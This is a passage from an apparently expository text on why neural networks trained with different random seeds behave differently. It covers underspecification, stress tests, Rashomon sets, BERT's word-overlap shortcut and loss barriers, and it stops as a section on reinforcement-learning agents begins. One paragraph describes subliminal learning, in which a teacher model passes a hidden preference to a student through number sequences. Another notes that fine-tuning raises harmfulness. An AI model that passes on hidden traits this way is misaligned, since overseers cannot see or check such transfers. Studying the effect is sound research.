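By this formula, sharing the first 0.5 per cent of training removes about 8 per cent of the disagreement, and sharing the first half removes 63 per cent. Early training matters most, but later training still drives the copies apart. This is consistent with the image experiment, because Kwok and colleagues disturbed a copy only once, whereas here the different order of the text kept pushing the copies in different directions.

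Models that differed only in their starting weights disagreed nearly as much as models that differed in both weights and data order. Changing the order as well added only about 4 per cent on average. Starting weights may also leave a trace that lasts through pretraining, as Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found with Pythia models of 160 million weights. They fine-tuned a "teacher" model to favour a particular animal, had it write sequences of numbers, and trained a "student" model on the numbers. They then counted how often the student's preference for the animal exceeded that of every control student:

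| What teacher and student shared before this experiment | Students above every control |
|---|---|
| Everything (the same pretrained model) | 97% |
| Starting weights, but not data order | 47% |
| Data order, but not starting weights | 16% |
| Neither | 19% |

Pythia models that began from the same weights were thus much better at passing on a preference, even after training on 300 billion tokens in different orders. This pattern may be specific to Pythia. In the OLMo family, the figure was 48 per cent for models that shared training text but not starting weights, and 37 per cent for models that shared starting weights but not training text.

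### Repeated runs of larger models

The models in PolyPythias are much smaller than current large language models. The largest has 410 million weights, while DeepSeek-V3, an open model from 2024, has 671 billion, about 1,600 times as many. The PolyPythias models are also base models, meaning they haven't had the later training that turns a language model into an assistant or an agent, so their similarity is weak evidence of how much two finished assistants would differ.

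Van der Wal and colleagues mention a larger 2024 project by Madaan and colleagues, which trained ten models of 7 billion weights on 210 billion tokens each, but its intermediate checkpoints are not public. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports three runs of a 3-billion-weight model with average test scores of 54.0, 54.3 and 54.5, though their scores on a grammar test spanned 1.6 points. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports eight runs with 1.3 billion weights and 100 billion tokens, in which accuracy on many tests varied greatly even when only the starting weights changed, while the models' ability to predict Wikipedia text stayed fairly constant. The two results are compatible because large differences on single tests can cancel out in an average.

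The broadest comparison comes from Ravanbakhsh and colleagues, who measured disagreement between seeds on web text from August 2026. They used PolyPythias and two families with three seeds per size, DataDecide and Delphi. In each family, disagreement fell slowly as a power of model size:

| Family | Disagreement in smaller models | Disagreement in larger models | Growth in size that halves it |
|---|---|---|---|
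| Pythia | 0.047 (14 million weights) | 0.030 (410 million) | about 150 times |
| DataDecide, trained on web text | 0.034 (76 million) | 0.021 (1.3 billion) | about 70 times |
| Delphi | 0.031 (447 million) | 0.016 (9.7 billion) | about 30 times |

The figures are divergences per byte of text, and the Pythia figures exclude runs with unusually high loss. The full Delphi suite extends to 25 billion weights, according to *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, a page from Marin, the open project that trained the suite.

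These results support the finding that larger models end up more alike, and extend it to models more than twenty times the size that Fehlauer and colleagues could study. The larger Delphi models also trained on more text, so size may not fully explain the effect. However, in the byte-level models, more text made little difference to disagreement after an early period. If the Delphi trend continued, which nobody has tested, two runs with 671 billion weights would still disagree about 43 per cent as much as two runs with 9.7 billion.

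Language models pretrained from different seeds share most of their avoidable loss. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimated how much of each model's loss a perfect predictor could avoid, and how much of that avoidable loss would disappear if the predictions of many seeds were pooled. For Delphi, pooling would remove about 9 per cent of it at the smallest size and 14 per cent at the largest. The rest was error that the seeds had in common. The seed-specific share grows with model size because shared errors shrink faster than disagreements between seeds, although its exact size depends on an uncertain estimate of the unavoidable loss.

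The disagreement was uneven, as it was with the rare words in the smaller Pythia models. It shrank most slowly on the tokens hardest to predict. It was also higher, sometimes several times higher, on specialised material such as chess games, folk tunes, chemical formulas and formal proofs than on ordinary web text.

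## Equal test scores, different results under stress tests

Language models trained with different seeds looked more alike when averaged over ordinary text than they did on chess games or chemical formulas. In a study released in 2020 and published in 2022, D'Amour and colleagues found that ordinary test scores can hide such differences in many kinds of network. They retrained image classifiers, language systems and medical models with changes that should not have mattered, usually a new seed. The models scored nearly the same on held-out data but differed more on specific tests, such as recognising blurred photographs or images from a new camera.

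### Underspecified and structural failures

D'Amour and colleagues use the word "pipeline" for the full procedure of training a model and validating it. Suppose the training data come from a distribution P, and ℓ(f(x), y) is the loss when model f receives input x and the right answer is y. The model's risk is its average loss over P:

R(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)].

A held-out test estimates a model's risk, which is its expected loss on inputs from the training distribution. A pipeline is underspecified if it could return many different models whose risk is close to the lowest achievable. This is harmless if all of those models behave acceptably wherever people use them, but it becomes a problem when they behave differently on inputs from some other distribution, because the held-out test gives no reason to prefer one to another.

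Models can also fail in new settings for a structural reason. Suppose a hospital's scanner prints a small mark on its images, and most images from the cancer ward carry it. If the mark adds information that the visible signs of disease do not, using it lowers a model's risk on that hospital's data. Every well-trained model will then use the mark, and all of them will do worse at a hospital whose scanner doesn't print it. But if the mark and the visible signs predict cancer equally well, models that rely on either belong to F*, and the seed may determine which one a model uses. Only the models that rely on the visible signs will work at the second hospital.

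The two failures call for different remedies. A developer facing a structural failure has to change the data or the objective, and may lose accuracy on the original distribution. With an underspecified pipeline, a better model with the same ordinary test score already exists, so the developer needs an extra requirement to select it. Retraining with new seeds helps to distinguish the two cases. If the runs differ, the training data did not determine the behaviour, but if they agree, the cause may be either structural or a shared bias.

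### An epidemic with several futures

A simulated epidemic shows how this can happen with only two adjustable numbers. The standard model divides N people into those who are susceptible (S), infected (I) and recovered. Each infected person passes on the disease at a rate of β per day while everyone else is susceptible, and stays infectious for D days on average. The number of infected people therefore changes at the rate

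dI/dt = β·(S/N)·I − I/D.

In the first weeks almost everyone is susceptible, so S/N is close to 1 and

dI/dt ≈ (β − 1/D)·I.

Infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. The early case counts reveal this difference but not β and D separately. Later, the epidemic runs short of susceptible people. Infections peak when S/N has fallen to 1/(βD), and the share of the population infected at that moment is

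1 − (1 + log βD)/(βD).

Here are three settings with the same early growth:

| β | D (days) | Early growth per day | Share infected at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 1.5% |
| 0.4 | 5 | 0.2 | 15% |
| 0.25 | 20 | 0.2 | 48% |

In all three settings, cases initially double about every three and a half days. But in a city of a million people, the predicted peak is about 15,000 simultaneous infections with the first setting and about 480,000 with the last.

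D'Amour and colleagues used gradient descent to fit β and D to simulated early counts. The fits matched the counts equally well, but the forecast peak depended on the initial value of D. As in the two-weight model, the starting point determined which of the equally good fits gradient descent found. Here, however, later counts would help distinguish the fits, because their curves separate once growth begins to slow.

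### Three kinds of stress test

In the epidemic example, researchers can see the difference in the forecast. With a deep network, they have to decide in advance which behaviour to examine, and D'Amour and colleagues did this in three ways.

A stratified evaluation divides the ordinary test set into groups, such as patients with different skin types, and scores each group separately. It can expose differences between models without any unfamiliar inputs. Suppose there are two groups, and one makes up 90 per cent of the test set. A model that gets 90 per cent right in both groups has the same overall score as one that gets 92 per cent right in the large group and 72 per cent in the small one.

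A shifted evaluation uses inputs from a different distribution, such as photographs with added blur. A contrastive evaluation changes one detail of an input, such as replacing "man" with "woman", and checks whether the output changes when it shouldn't. Unlike an average score, this shows whether a particular prediction depends on that detail.

### Image classifiers

For the image experiments, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, on ImageNet. Only the seed differed. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network that had already learned from 300 million images. All 30 started from the same pretrained weights, but differed in the fine-tuning seed and in how the researchers set the starting weights of the new final layer. The stress tests included strongly corrupted versions of the ImageNet test photographs and ObjectNet, a collection of everyday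 objects photographed in unusual positions and places. The table gives average accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation across runs in percentage points:

| Test images | ResNet-50 average | ResNet-50 spread | BiT average | BiT spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9 | 0.1 | 86.2 | 0.1 |
| Pixelated | 19.7 | 2.4 | 55.5 | 0.8 |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 | 0.8 | 46.2 | 1.9 |
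| Motion blur | 10.0 | 0.7 | 51.5 | 0.8 |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 | 0.3 | 72.3 | 0.2 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 | 0.2 | 52.0 | 0.5 |

The spread on pixelated images was more than 20 times the spread on the ordinary test set. Chance in the choice of test images cannot explain this, since with 50,000 images and independent errors it would produce a spread of less than 0.2 points. The ResNet-50 runs stayed close together on brightness and ObjectNet, so the size of the spread depends heavily on the test. *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (D'Amour and Heller, 2021), a plain-language account of the study, uses one arbitrarily chosen run to illustrate that doing well under one corruption may be a poor guide to performance under another. A developer therefore can't simply test one corruption and keep the run that does best.

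### Medical images

Each of the two medical-imaging experiments used ten runs that differed only in the fine-tuning seed. In one experiment, the networks were trained to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The training photographs came from several types of camera, and the stress test used photographs from a type that was absent from training. D'Amour and Heller report that accuracy on the new camera type varied more across seeds than the ordinary test results suggested.

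Some of the differences were in calibration, or how closely the predicted probability of disease matched how often patients actually had it. D'Amour and colleagues found that two retinal networks were almost equally well calibrated for the familiar cameras. Their calibration differed for the new camera, so a doctor could not have interpreted a predicted risk of 30 per cent in the same way for both.

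The other networks identified skin conditions from photographs. Their overall accuracy was stable across seeds, but their accuracy within skin-type groups varied more. This evidence is weaker than the pixelation result because scores for small groups are noisier. Some patients may also be in the wrong group, since trained laypeople estimated the skin types from photographs.

### Gendered correlations in language models

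In the language experiment, D'Amour and colleagues separated the randomness of pretraining from that of fine-tuning. They pretrained BERT five times with different seeds, then fine-tuned each model 20 times for each task, giving 100 models per task. The tasks included rating how similar two sentences are in meaning and working out whom a pronoun refers to. The stress tests measured whether the models relied on stereotypes about occupations.

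For the similarity task, each model rated how similar "A man is walking" was to "A nurse is walking", then did the same with "woman" in place of "man". The gap between the two ratings shows how strongly the model associates nurses with one gender. The researchers repeated this for many occupations and correlated the gaps with the share of women in each. The correlation ranged from roughly 0.3 to 0.7 across the 100 models, and from about 0.25 to 0.5 in the pronoun task. Ordinary test scores differed little and only weakly predicted which models relied most on gender.

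Models fine-tuned from the same pretrained copy of BERT tended to resemble one another in this respect. The pretraining seed therefore still affected the models after fine-tuning, so a developer who fine-tunes one downloaded model many times will miss this part of the variation. The study also applied syntactic stress tests to BERT.

### Health records and genetic scores

Arbitrary choices other than the seed also mattered. D'Amour and colleagues trained recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, to predict from hospital records whether a patient would soon develop acute kidney injury. They varied both the seed and the type of recurrent unit, a design choice that made little difference to the ordinary score.

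Hospital records contain information about both the patient's body and how the hospital operates. Staff order different tests at different times of day, so the time of a blood test can help predict kidney illness even though it has no direct effect on the kidneys. The researchers scored the models separately by time of day, then shifted the recorded times and removed all but a basic set of blood tests. The models' scores spread further apart, and the changes reversed different predictions in different models. Two hospitals using equally accurate models could raise alarms for different patients after a change in ward routine.

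D'Amour and colleagues also tested polygenic risk scores, which are not neural networks. A polygenic risk score adds up the small effects of many genetic variants. Neighbouring variants are usually inherited together, so within one population several of them carry nearly the same information. The researchers built 1,000 scores for pressure inside the eye by choosing one variant at random from each cluster. The scores predicted about equally well for people from the population used to build them, but differed more in accuracy for people from other populations. Variants that are inherited together in one population may not be in another, so the choice of variant can matter there even if it made little difference in the original population.

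These experiments show that the problem occurs in several fields, but not how often. The team chose stress tests relevant to each application and aimed some at cues they already suspected the models might use.

### Rashomon sets and individual decisions

Statisticians studied the choice among equally good models long before deep learning. In 2001 Leo Breiman named the existence of many such models after *Rashomon*, a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same events. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) defines a Rashomon set as all models in a given class whose test error is within a tolerance ε of a reference model's error. If the reference model is wrong 10 per cent of the time and ε is 1 percentage point, a model with an error rate of 10.8 per cent belongs to the set. Such a set can be much larger than the region of models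 that training can reach.

Models in a Rashomon set may make the same predictions for different reasons, or may give conflicting predictions for the same person. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019) calls the second case predictive multiplicity. Even two models that each get 90 per cent of yes-or-no decisions right will disagree on 20 per cent of them if they never make the same mistake. According to *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026), earlier work found that predictions vary most near decision boundaries and that this disproportionately affects people from minority groups. Most of this research concerns conflicts over familiar inputs, while the Google team was mainly interested in what happens when conditions change.

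The number of models needed to find conflicting predictions depends on how the models differ. In *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026), a small set of models gave nearly the same estimate of multiplicity, the disagreement among similarly accurate models, as a set of about 2 million. The small set worked because its models differed in both training data and model parameters. Adding more models that varied in only one of these would have worked much less well.

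### How much of the spread is luck

Some differences between runs come only from the choice of test examples. For *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023), Jordan trained a small image network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10. Even after long training, the best and worst runs differed by 1.4 percentage points on the 10,000 test images. But when Jordan split those images in half, the runs that scored in the top quarter on one half beat the average run by only 0.02 points on the other.

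Jordan explains this by treating each error as an independent coin toss. If a share εᵢ of runs misclassify image i, independent errors on n images would give test accuracy a variance of

(1/n²)·Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ).

For CIFAR-10 this predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and the observed figure was 0.149. Subtracting the predicted variance from the observed variance leaves a standard deviation of about 0.03 points for real differences in accuracy between runs. All the runs were almost equally good overall, but they disagreed about individual images. For example, 36 per cent of them classified one test image correctly.

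The same method gave a larger estimate of variation under a shift. Across 1,000 ImageNet runs that differed only in seed, the real standard deviation was 0.034 points on ordinary photographs and 0.257 on sketches, which is more than seven times as large but still small in absolute terms. At that level of variation, the best and worst of 50 runs should differ by a little over 1 point on sketches. The 2.4-point spread on pixelated images is therefore unusually large for image classifiers.

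### When ordinary scores predict shifted scores

A stronger objection is that models' ordinary scores often predict how they will do on shifted data. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, evaluated more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to modern deep networks. They plotted each model's accuracy on ordinary data against its accuracy on shifted data, after converting both with the probit function. This turns a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so that 50 per cent becomes 0, 84 per cent becomes 1 and 97.7 per cent becomes 2. In many cases the points lay close to a straight line:

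| Training data | Shifted test | Models | Variation explained by ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | A newly collected version | 1,060 | 99.7% |
| ImageNet | A newly collected version | 219 | 99.6% |
| Satellite images | Later years, worst region | 162 | 98.4% |
| Wildlife photographs | New camera locations | 66 | 88.1% |

The wildlife figure is for pretrained models; for models trained from scratch it was 53.6 per cent. In the other settings where they tested this, changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data generally moved the model along the line instead of off it. If this held everywhere, a developer could choose the model with the best ordinary score and have little reason to worry about the rest of F*.

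These figures allow more underspecification than they may seem to, because the models ranged from poor to excellent. Suppose the models' accuracies on the shifted data have a standard deviation of 15 points, and ordinary accuracy explains 99 per cent of the variance. The unexplained 1 per cent still has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, which is larger than most of the spreads in the ResNet-50 experiment. Models with the same ordinary score can therefore differ noticeably on the shifted data, even when a line fits the full set of models almost perfectly.

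Under some shifts, accuracy on the original data does not reliably predict accuracy on the new data. Miller and colleagues trained models to detect tumours in tissue images and tested them on images from a new hospital. Models with 95 per cent accuracy on the original hospitals scored between about 50 per cent, no better than guessing, and 95 per cent at the new one. Large differences remained after averaging ten runs of each model, so the model's design mattered as well as the seed. Strong data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images, reduced the variation but did not eliminate it.

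Miller and colleagues use a simple mathematical model to suggest when to expect a line. Two classes are round clouds of points in d dimensions, and the shift moves the clouds in a random direction and changes their separation and width. When d is large, a random direction is almost perpendicular to the one direction that any given linear classifier uses, so the move barely affects that classifier. The changes in separation and width affect all the classifiers in the same way. Miller and colleagues prove that departures from the line shrink in proportion to 1/√d. The proof fails if someone chooses the direction after looking at the classifiers.

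This partly reconciles the two studies. In the two-weight example, models differ greatly on the input (1, −1) because it lies exactly along the direction that the training data don't constrain. A shift unrelated to the models' differences tends to preserve their ranking, but a test aimed at a suspected shortcut may change it. Real shifts don't always fit either case, and nobody has a reliable way to tell beforehand which one applies. *Predicting Is Not Understanding* trains several models under a constraint that forces them to use different features, most of which standard training missed. It similarly concludes that ordinary validation scores cannot identify the best model for shifted data without further assumptions.

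### Whether larger pretrained models narrow the spread

Pretraining does not consistently reduce these differences, even though every fine-tuned copy starts with the same broad knowledge. The spread among BiT models was two-thirds smaller than among ResNet-50 models on pixelated images, but more than twice as large on images with altered contrast. Jordan found clearer evidence of this by fine-tuning two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases. The estimated real spread was 0.21 points for the smaller model and 2.08 for the larger one, whose fine-tuning was unstable.

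The most direct recent test is in speech recognition. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) took a released system built around a language model with 2 billion weights and trained it further on 460 hours of audiobook recordings. All six runs started from identical weights, so the seed mainly affected dropout, which switches off random units during training, and the order of the data. On held-out audiobooks, the runs' word error rates were within 0.04 percentage points of one another. On Common Voice, which volunteers recorded, the rates spanned 8.57 points, and the run with the lowest error rate on audiobooks had the highest.

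Common Voice recordings are harder than the audiobooks as well as different in kind, so Ginjala and colleagues also tested difficult audiobook recordings. The standard deviation across seeds was 1.1 per cent of the average error on easy audiobooks, 4.7 per cent on difficult ones and 18.6 per cent on Common Voice. Difficulty therefore explains part of the increase, but the change in the kind of recording seems to explain more. Most of the variation across seeds remained when the team turned off dropout, which suggests that data order is the main cause, though they did not eliminate small random differences in the hardware's calculations.

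In a version with 8 billion weights, the spans were 0.06 points on audiobooks and 2.66 on Common Voice. The larger system may be more consistent, but this comparison used only three seeds. Three runs typically span about two-thirds as much as six, which explains only part of the reduction. The evidence also comes from one family of models.

More varied data had a clearer effect. Ginjala and colleagues compared the influence of the seed with that of a design choice, how strongly the system compresses audio before passing it to the language model. With 460 hours of training data, the seed produced more variation than compression in 23 of 30 combinations of demographic category and measure of unequal performance. With 960 hours, including more varied recordings, it produced more in only 6. Quantity alone is unlikely to be the reason, because the seed's influence had grown when they increased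 the clean audiobook data from 100 to 460 hours. Training on the 460 hours three times instead of once also increased it.

Even ordinary scores don't always become more consistent as models get larger. *The FID Lottery* (2026) trained image generators of four sizes with different seeds and measured how closely the statistics of their images matched those of real images. The standard deviation of the scores stayed between about 0.7 and 2.1 per cent of the average at every size and stage of training. This was not a stress test, so it doesn't show whether the generators would respond differently to unusual requests.

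Runs may also fall into separate groups. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) found that on some tasks, including handling inputs longer than those in training, some seeds succeed while others fail. Increasing a model's size changes the probability of success. If failed runs score 0 and successful ones score 100, the standard deviation is 30 points when 10 per cent succeed, 50 when half do, and 30 again when 90 per cent do. Scale can therefore widen the spread before narrowing it, so two model sizes are not enough to establish a trend.

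The choice of what to randomise also affects the apparent spread. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) examines a way to estimate accuracy on unlabelled, shifted data from how often several models agree. The models must differ enough for this to work, and they may not if all of them are lightly fine-tuned from one pretrained network. Of the ways tested to vary copies of a single pretrained model, only giving each copy a different random final layer made the method reliable. Using models pretrained on different datasets also worked. A narrow spread among fine-tuned copies may therefore reflect a limited choice of what to vary. In the speech results, however, changing only the seed sometimes produced a wide spread, even though every run started from identical weights.

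Variation between training runs matters even when comparing two finished systems. Researchers usually report uncertainty by resampling the test examples, which does not include the effect of retraining. Ginjala and colleagues found that error rates for Black speakers, the group the speech system served worst, spanned 4.68 points across six seeds, while the usual 95 per cent interval for one run was only 1.76 points wide. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) uses simulations to show that, in medical imaging, it takes stronger evidence to conclude that one model is better than another once the calculation includes variation between seeds.

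## One hundred fine-tuned copies of BERT

When two runs score differently on a stress test, one may simply make more mistakes, or the two may have learned different rules. Many runs and a test designed around a particular rule help distinguish these cases. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) used both in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. They fine-tuned BERT 100 times on the same task, starting from the same pretrained weights each time. The seed changed only the order of the training examples and the starting weights of a small classifier added on top.

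### The word-overlap shortcut

The task was natural language inference. Given two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, the model decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. The training examples came from MNLI, a large collection of such pairs.

A model can do well on this task by answering "implies" whenever all the words of the hypothesis appear in the premise. This shortcut gives the right answer for the premise "The nurse thanked the pilot yesterday" and the hypothesis "The nurse thanked the pilot". It fails for "The nurse thanked the pilot" and "The pilot thanked the nurse", which contain the same words but describe different events. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, had built a test set called HANS to detect this shortcut and two related ones. HANS includes pairs on which the shortcuts succeed and pairs on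 which they fail.

On ordinary held-out MNLI examples, all 100 runs scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent. On average, two runs chose the same label for 93.1 per cent of the examples. All 100 were right on 6,526 of the 9,815 examples and all were wrong on 526.

On HANS, the runs were reasonably consistent in five of the six main categories. In the sixth, where every word overlaps but the premise does not imply the hypothesis, accuracy ranged from 5 to 55 per cent. HANS has only two answers, so guessing would score 50 per cent. This category has five parts, shown here with invented examples of each kind:

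| Premise | Hypothesis (not implied) | Lowest run | Highest run | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The nurse thanked the pilot | The pilot thanked the nurse | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| The guest near the cook saw the waiters | The waiters saw the cook | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| The guards met the poet who the king praised | The poet met the king | 9% | 67% | 33% |
| The guards met the poet and the king | The poet met the king | 12% | 72% | 45% |
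| The pilot was thanked by the nurse | The pilot thanked the nurse | 0% | 4% | 1% |

All the runs failed on the passive sentences in the last row, so the seed made little difference there. They also scored at least 99 per cent on passive sentences where the implication does hold, but the shortcut gives the right answer for those. In the other four rows, even the best runs did only modestly better than guessing. No run had mastered the grammar, but some relied on word overlap much more than others.

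McCoy and colleagues conjectured that the loss has many low points that training is equally likely to reach, so small chance differences determine where a run ends up. They suggested stronger inductive biases or more representative training data as remedies, but did not test the explanation or the remedies.

### Blending two sets of weights

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, looked for these low points using the same 100 models. If θA and θB are the finished weights of two models, a blend of them has the weights

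θ = αθA + (1 − α)θB.

As α goes from 0 to 1, the blend moves in a straight line from model B to model A. At each step of 0.1, Juneja and colleagues measured the blend's loss on 512 ordinary MNLI examples, without training it further. As in the earlier copying experiments, a rise in loss along this line is a barrier. Two models with no barrier between them lie in the same region of low loss, or basin.

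Models in the same basin can behave differently. In the two-weight model, every blend of the perfect solutions (0.7, 0.3) and (0.2, 0.8) also has weights that sum to 1, so there is no barrier between them, yet the two solutions give different outputs on (1, −1). A barrier can also separate models that behave identically. Suppose a model outputs u·v·x and the target is x. The weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1) compute the same function, but the blend halfway between them is (0, 0), which outputs zero for every input. Only experiments can therefore show whether basins correspond to strategies.

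Juneja and colleagues first compared the five BERT runs that did best on the HANS word-overlap pairs with the five that did worst. Blending the weights of two runs from the same group generally kept the loss low, but blending a good run with a bad one tended to produce a loss barrier. The barrier appeared on ordinary MNLI examples, even though the two groups scored almost equally well on them.

They then found the largest barrier on any stretch of the line between each pair of the 100 models, and used these barriers to sort the models into two clusters. The smaller cluster, of 12 models, averaged 9.6 per cent accuracy on the word-overlap pairs, compared with 30.1 per cent for the larger cluster. Ordinary accuracy was 83.9 per cent for the smaller cluster and 84.4 per cent for the larger.

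The 12 models behaved roughly as if a sentence were an unordered collection of words. Models in the larger cluster used a different shortcut. They were more likely to treat any complete clause in the premise as implied, and so to conclude from "If the train left, the guard waved" that the train left. A model needs some grasp of sentence structure to make that mistake, because it has to recognise the clause. The two clusters therefore differ in what information they use as well as in how often they are wrong, even though all of these models began as the same pretrained network.

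The order of the units does not seem to explain the barriers. When Juneja and colleagues applied the matching method from "Git Re-Basin", they found that the units already lined up, although a better method might find another ordering. Longer training did not bring all the models into one cluster. In 100 further runs of BERT on a paraphrase task, models near the boundary between clusters sometimes drifted into the larger one, but those deep inside either cluster settled further into it.

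The 12 models also had lower ordinary accuracy, which could mean they were just slightly worse overall. Juneja and colleagues argue against this because the clusters are easier to tell apart by their word-overlap scores than by their ordinary ones. Models that resisted the clause shortcut also tended to have lower ordinary accuracy, the opposite of what a difference in general quality would produce. This reply works less well for the paraphrase task, where the clusters differed by 0.7 points on the ordinary test and only 1.2 on the stress test, and the ordinary score separated them more cleanly.

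Loss barriers separate the two clusters only along straight paths. Juneja and colleagues found curved paths between the clusters along which the ordinary loss stayed nearly constant. The clusters are therefore more like two parts of one winding valley than separate basins, though training did not move the most settled models from one to the other.

Fine-tuned copies of RoBERTa formed no clear clusters and did much better on the word-overlap pairs. RoBERTa has the same architecture as BERT but was pretrained for longer, with a slightly different objective. In BERT itself, training the new classifier alone before fine-tuning the whole network removed most of the clustering.

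### Separate rules or a sliding scale

Sorting the 100 models by HANS score is probably not quite the same as sorting them by basin, though *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes the two as essentially equivalent. The best of the 12 models scored about 16 per cent on the word-overlap pairs. Scores in the larger cluster averaged 30 per cent, with a standard deviation of 11 points, so some of its members probably did no better. Juneja and colleagues also note that models in the larger cluster behave slightly more like the other group the closer they are to the boundary.

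Small networks trained from scratch can divide more sharply. Zhao and colleagues trained language models with 80 seeds on sentences that fitted two rules for forming English questions. To turn "The dog that can swim has slept" into a question, a speaker moves "has", the main verb's auxiliary, to the front. A model that follows word order alone might move "can" because it comes first. On test sentences that separate the two rules, a model that follows the grammatical rule scores 100 per cent and one that follows the word-order rule scores 0. With several mixtures of training data, the runs clustered near one extreme or the other, so their average could be 60 per cent even if no run scored near 60.

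The split depended on model size. With one mixture of training data, three-layer models clustered around 70 per cent, while most six-layer models reached 100 per cent and some fell to 0. The larger models were more likely to apply one rule consistently, but the rule varied between models.

Some runs never settle on a rule. In similar experiments, *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) reports that training loss and ordinary accuracy were stable for every seed, but accuracy on the separating sentences was stable only in runs that settled on one rule. In the other runs, it rose and fell throughout training. A middling score on a stress test can therefore come from a model that hasn't settled on either rule, and the score may depend on when training stopped.

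### Separating the pretraining seed from the fine-tuning seed

McCoy and colleagues suspected that their runs would have varied even more if each had started from a separately pretrained BERT. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, made it possible to check. They pretrained BERT 25 times, changing the starting weights and the order of the data, and fine-tuned each model five times per task. They then counted how often two fine-tuned models gave the same answer:

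| Test | Same pretraining seed | Different pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MNLI examples | 93.6% | 90.1% |
| HANS pairs where the shortcuts fail | 88.3% | 81.9% |

The fine-tuning seed differed in every pair of models. Changing the pretraining seed as well increased disagreement from 6.4 to 9.9 per cent on MNLI and from 11.7 to 18.1 per cent on HANS. In both cases, models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model disagreed about two-thirds as often as models fine-tuned from different ones, so fine-tuning alone produces much of the variation. On the HANS pairs, accuracy varied by nearly 20 points depending on the pretraining seed.

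For other behaviours, pretraining matters more. Sellam and colleagues measured how closely the models' handling of pronouns followed the gender balance of occupations, a behaviour that D'Amour and colleagues had already linked to the pretraining seed. They averaged this correlation over the five runs for each of the 25 pretrained models, and the averages had a standard deviation of 0.11. If the pretraining seed had made no difference, the standard deviation would have been about 0.05, because averaging five runs cancels out much of the variation between them. A follow-up with 25 runs for each of two pretrained models gave average correlations of 0.37 and 0.57, a gap too large to attribute to chance.

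However, the design of this test favours the pretraining seed, because BERT's weights were frozen and the second seed could change only the small network trained on top. In the MNLI runs, fine-tuning could change the whole model.

### Fine-tuning newer language models

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) notes that comparisons across several seeds are still rare for large models because of the cost. Recent studies typically use three to five seeds, too few to reveal a group as small as the 12 models in 100.

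The seed can affect how much fine-tuning reduces a model's safety. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) fine-tuned four models with five seeds each. Harmfulness rose well above the original model's level in every case, but the size of the rise varied. The largest gap was in a Llama model with about a billion weights, which scored 0.73 for harmfulness with one seed and 0.82 with another after the same fine-tuning. Some of that gap may come from randomness in generating the answers.

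*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) used LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that needs fewer computing resources because it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small matrices added to them. When the researchers repeated one recipe with only the seed changed, the variance between runs was roughly twice the variance expected from the choice of test questions. Some of the differences they had earlier attributed to better or worse recipes were smaller than their method could detect.

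Runs with similar accuracy can also differ in their individual answers. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned the large version of RoBERTa, a 2019 model, with five seeds. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, accuracy averaged 85 per cent with a standard deviation of 0.24 points, but two runs still gave different answers to about 5 per cent of the questions. The paper also reports that on a paraphrase task, pairs of runs with about 90 per cent accuracy were both correct only 52 per cent of the time. This cannot be right as printed, because two runs with that accuracy must both be correct at least about 80 per cent of the time.

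In a recent experiment on the two kinds of seed, Yang and Park took seven of the small pretrained city models described earlier and fine-tuned each with 14 different data orders. Models that had generalised well or badly to mixed groups of cities continued to do so, and only those near the borderline varied much with the fine-tuning seed. Neither the starting weights nor the data order alone explained why a pretraining run was good. When Yang and Park recombined the starting weights and data orders of ten runs, a run's original score did not predict how well its starting weights or its data order would do in a new combination.

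This pattern suggests that BERT may have split into clusters, while RoBERTa did not, because BERT was a borderline case. Its pretraining may have made information about sentence structure available, but not dominant enough for every fine-tuned copy to rely on it, so small random differences in fine-tuning could push a copy towards either strategy. Nobody has tested this explanation directly. If it is right, the influence of the fine-tuning seed depends on how strongly pretraining already favours one strategy, and a newer model could be consistent on word order but still borderline on something harder.

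## Maze agents that learn different goals from different seeds

The BERT runs learned different rules for judging sentences, and networks that choose actions can also learn different goals. Much of the evidence for this comes from reinforcement learning, in which a network called an agent repeatedly observes a situation and chooses an action. The environment then returns a new situation and sometimes a numerical reward. The training algorithm adjusts the network's weights to make actions that led to more reward more likely. Nobody gives the agent the right answers, so it has to find them by trial and error.

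Reinforcement learning can magnify differences between seeds because the agent's behaviour determines what data it gets next. Two agents that happen to turn different ways early in training visit different places and learn from different experiences afterwards, whereas two image classifiers with different seeds usually learn from the same photographs in a different order.

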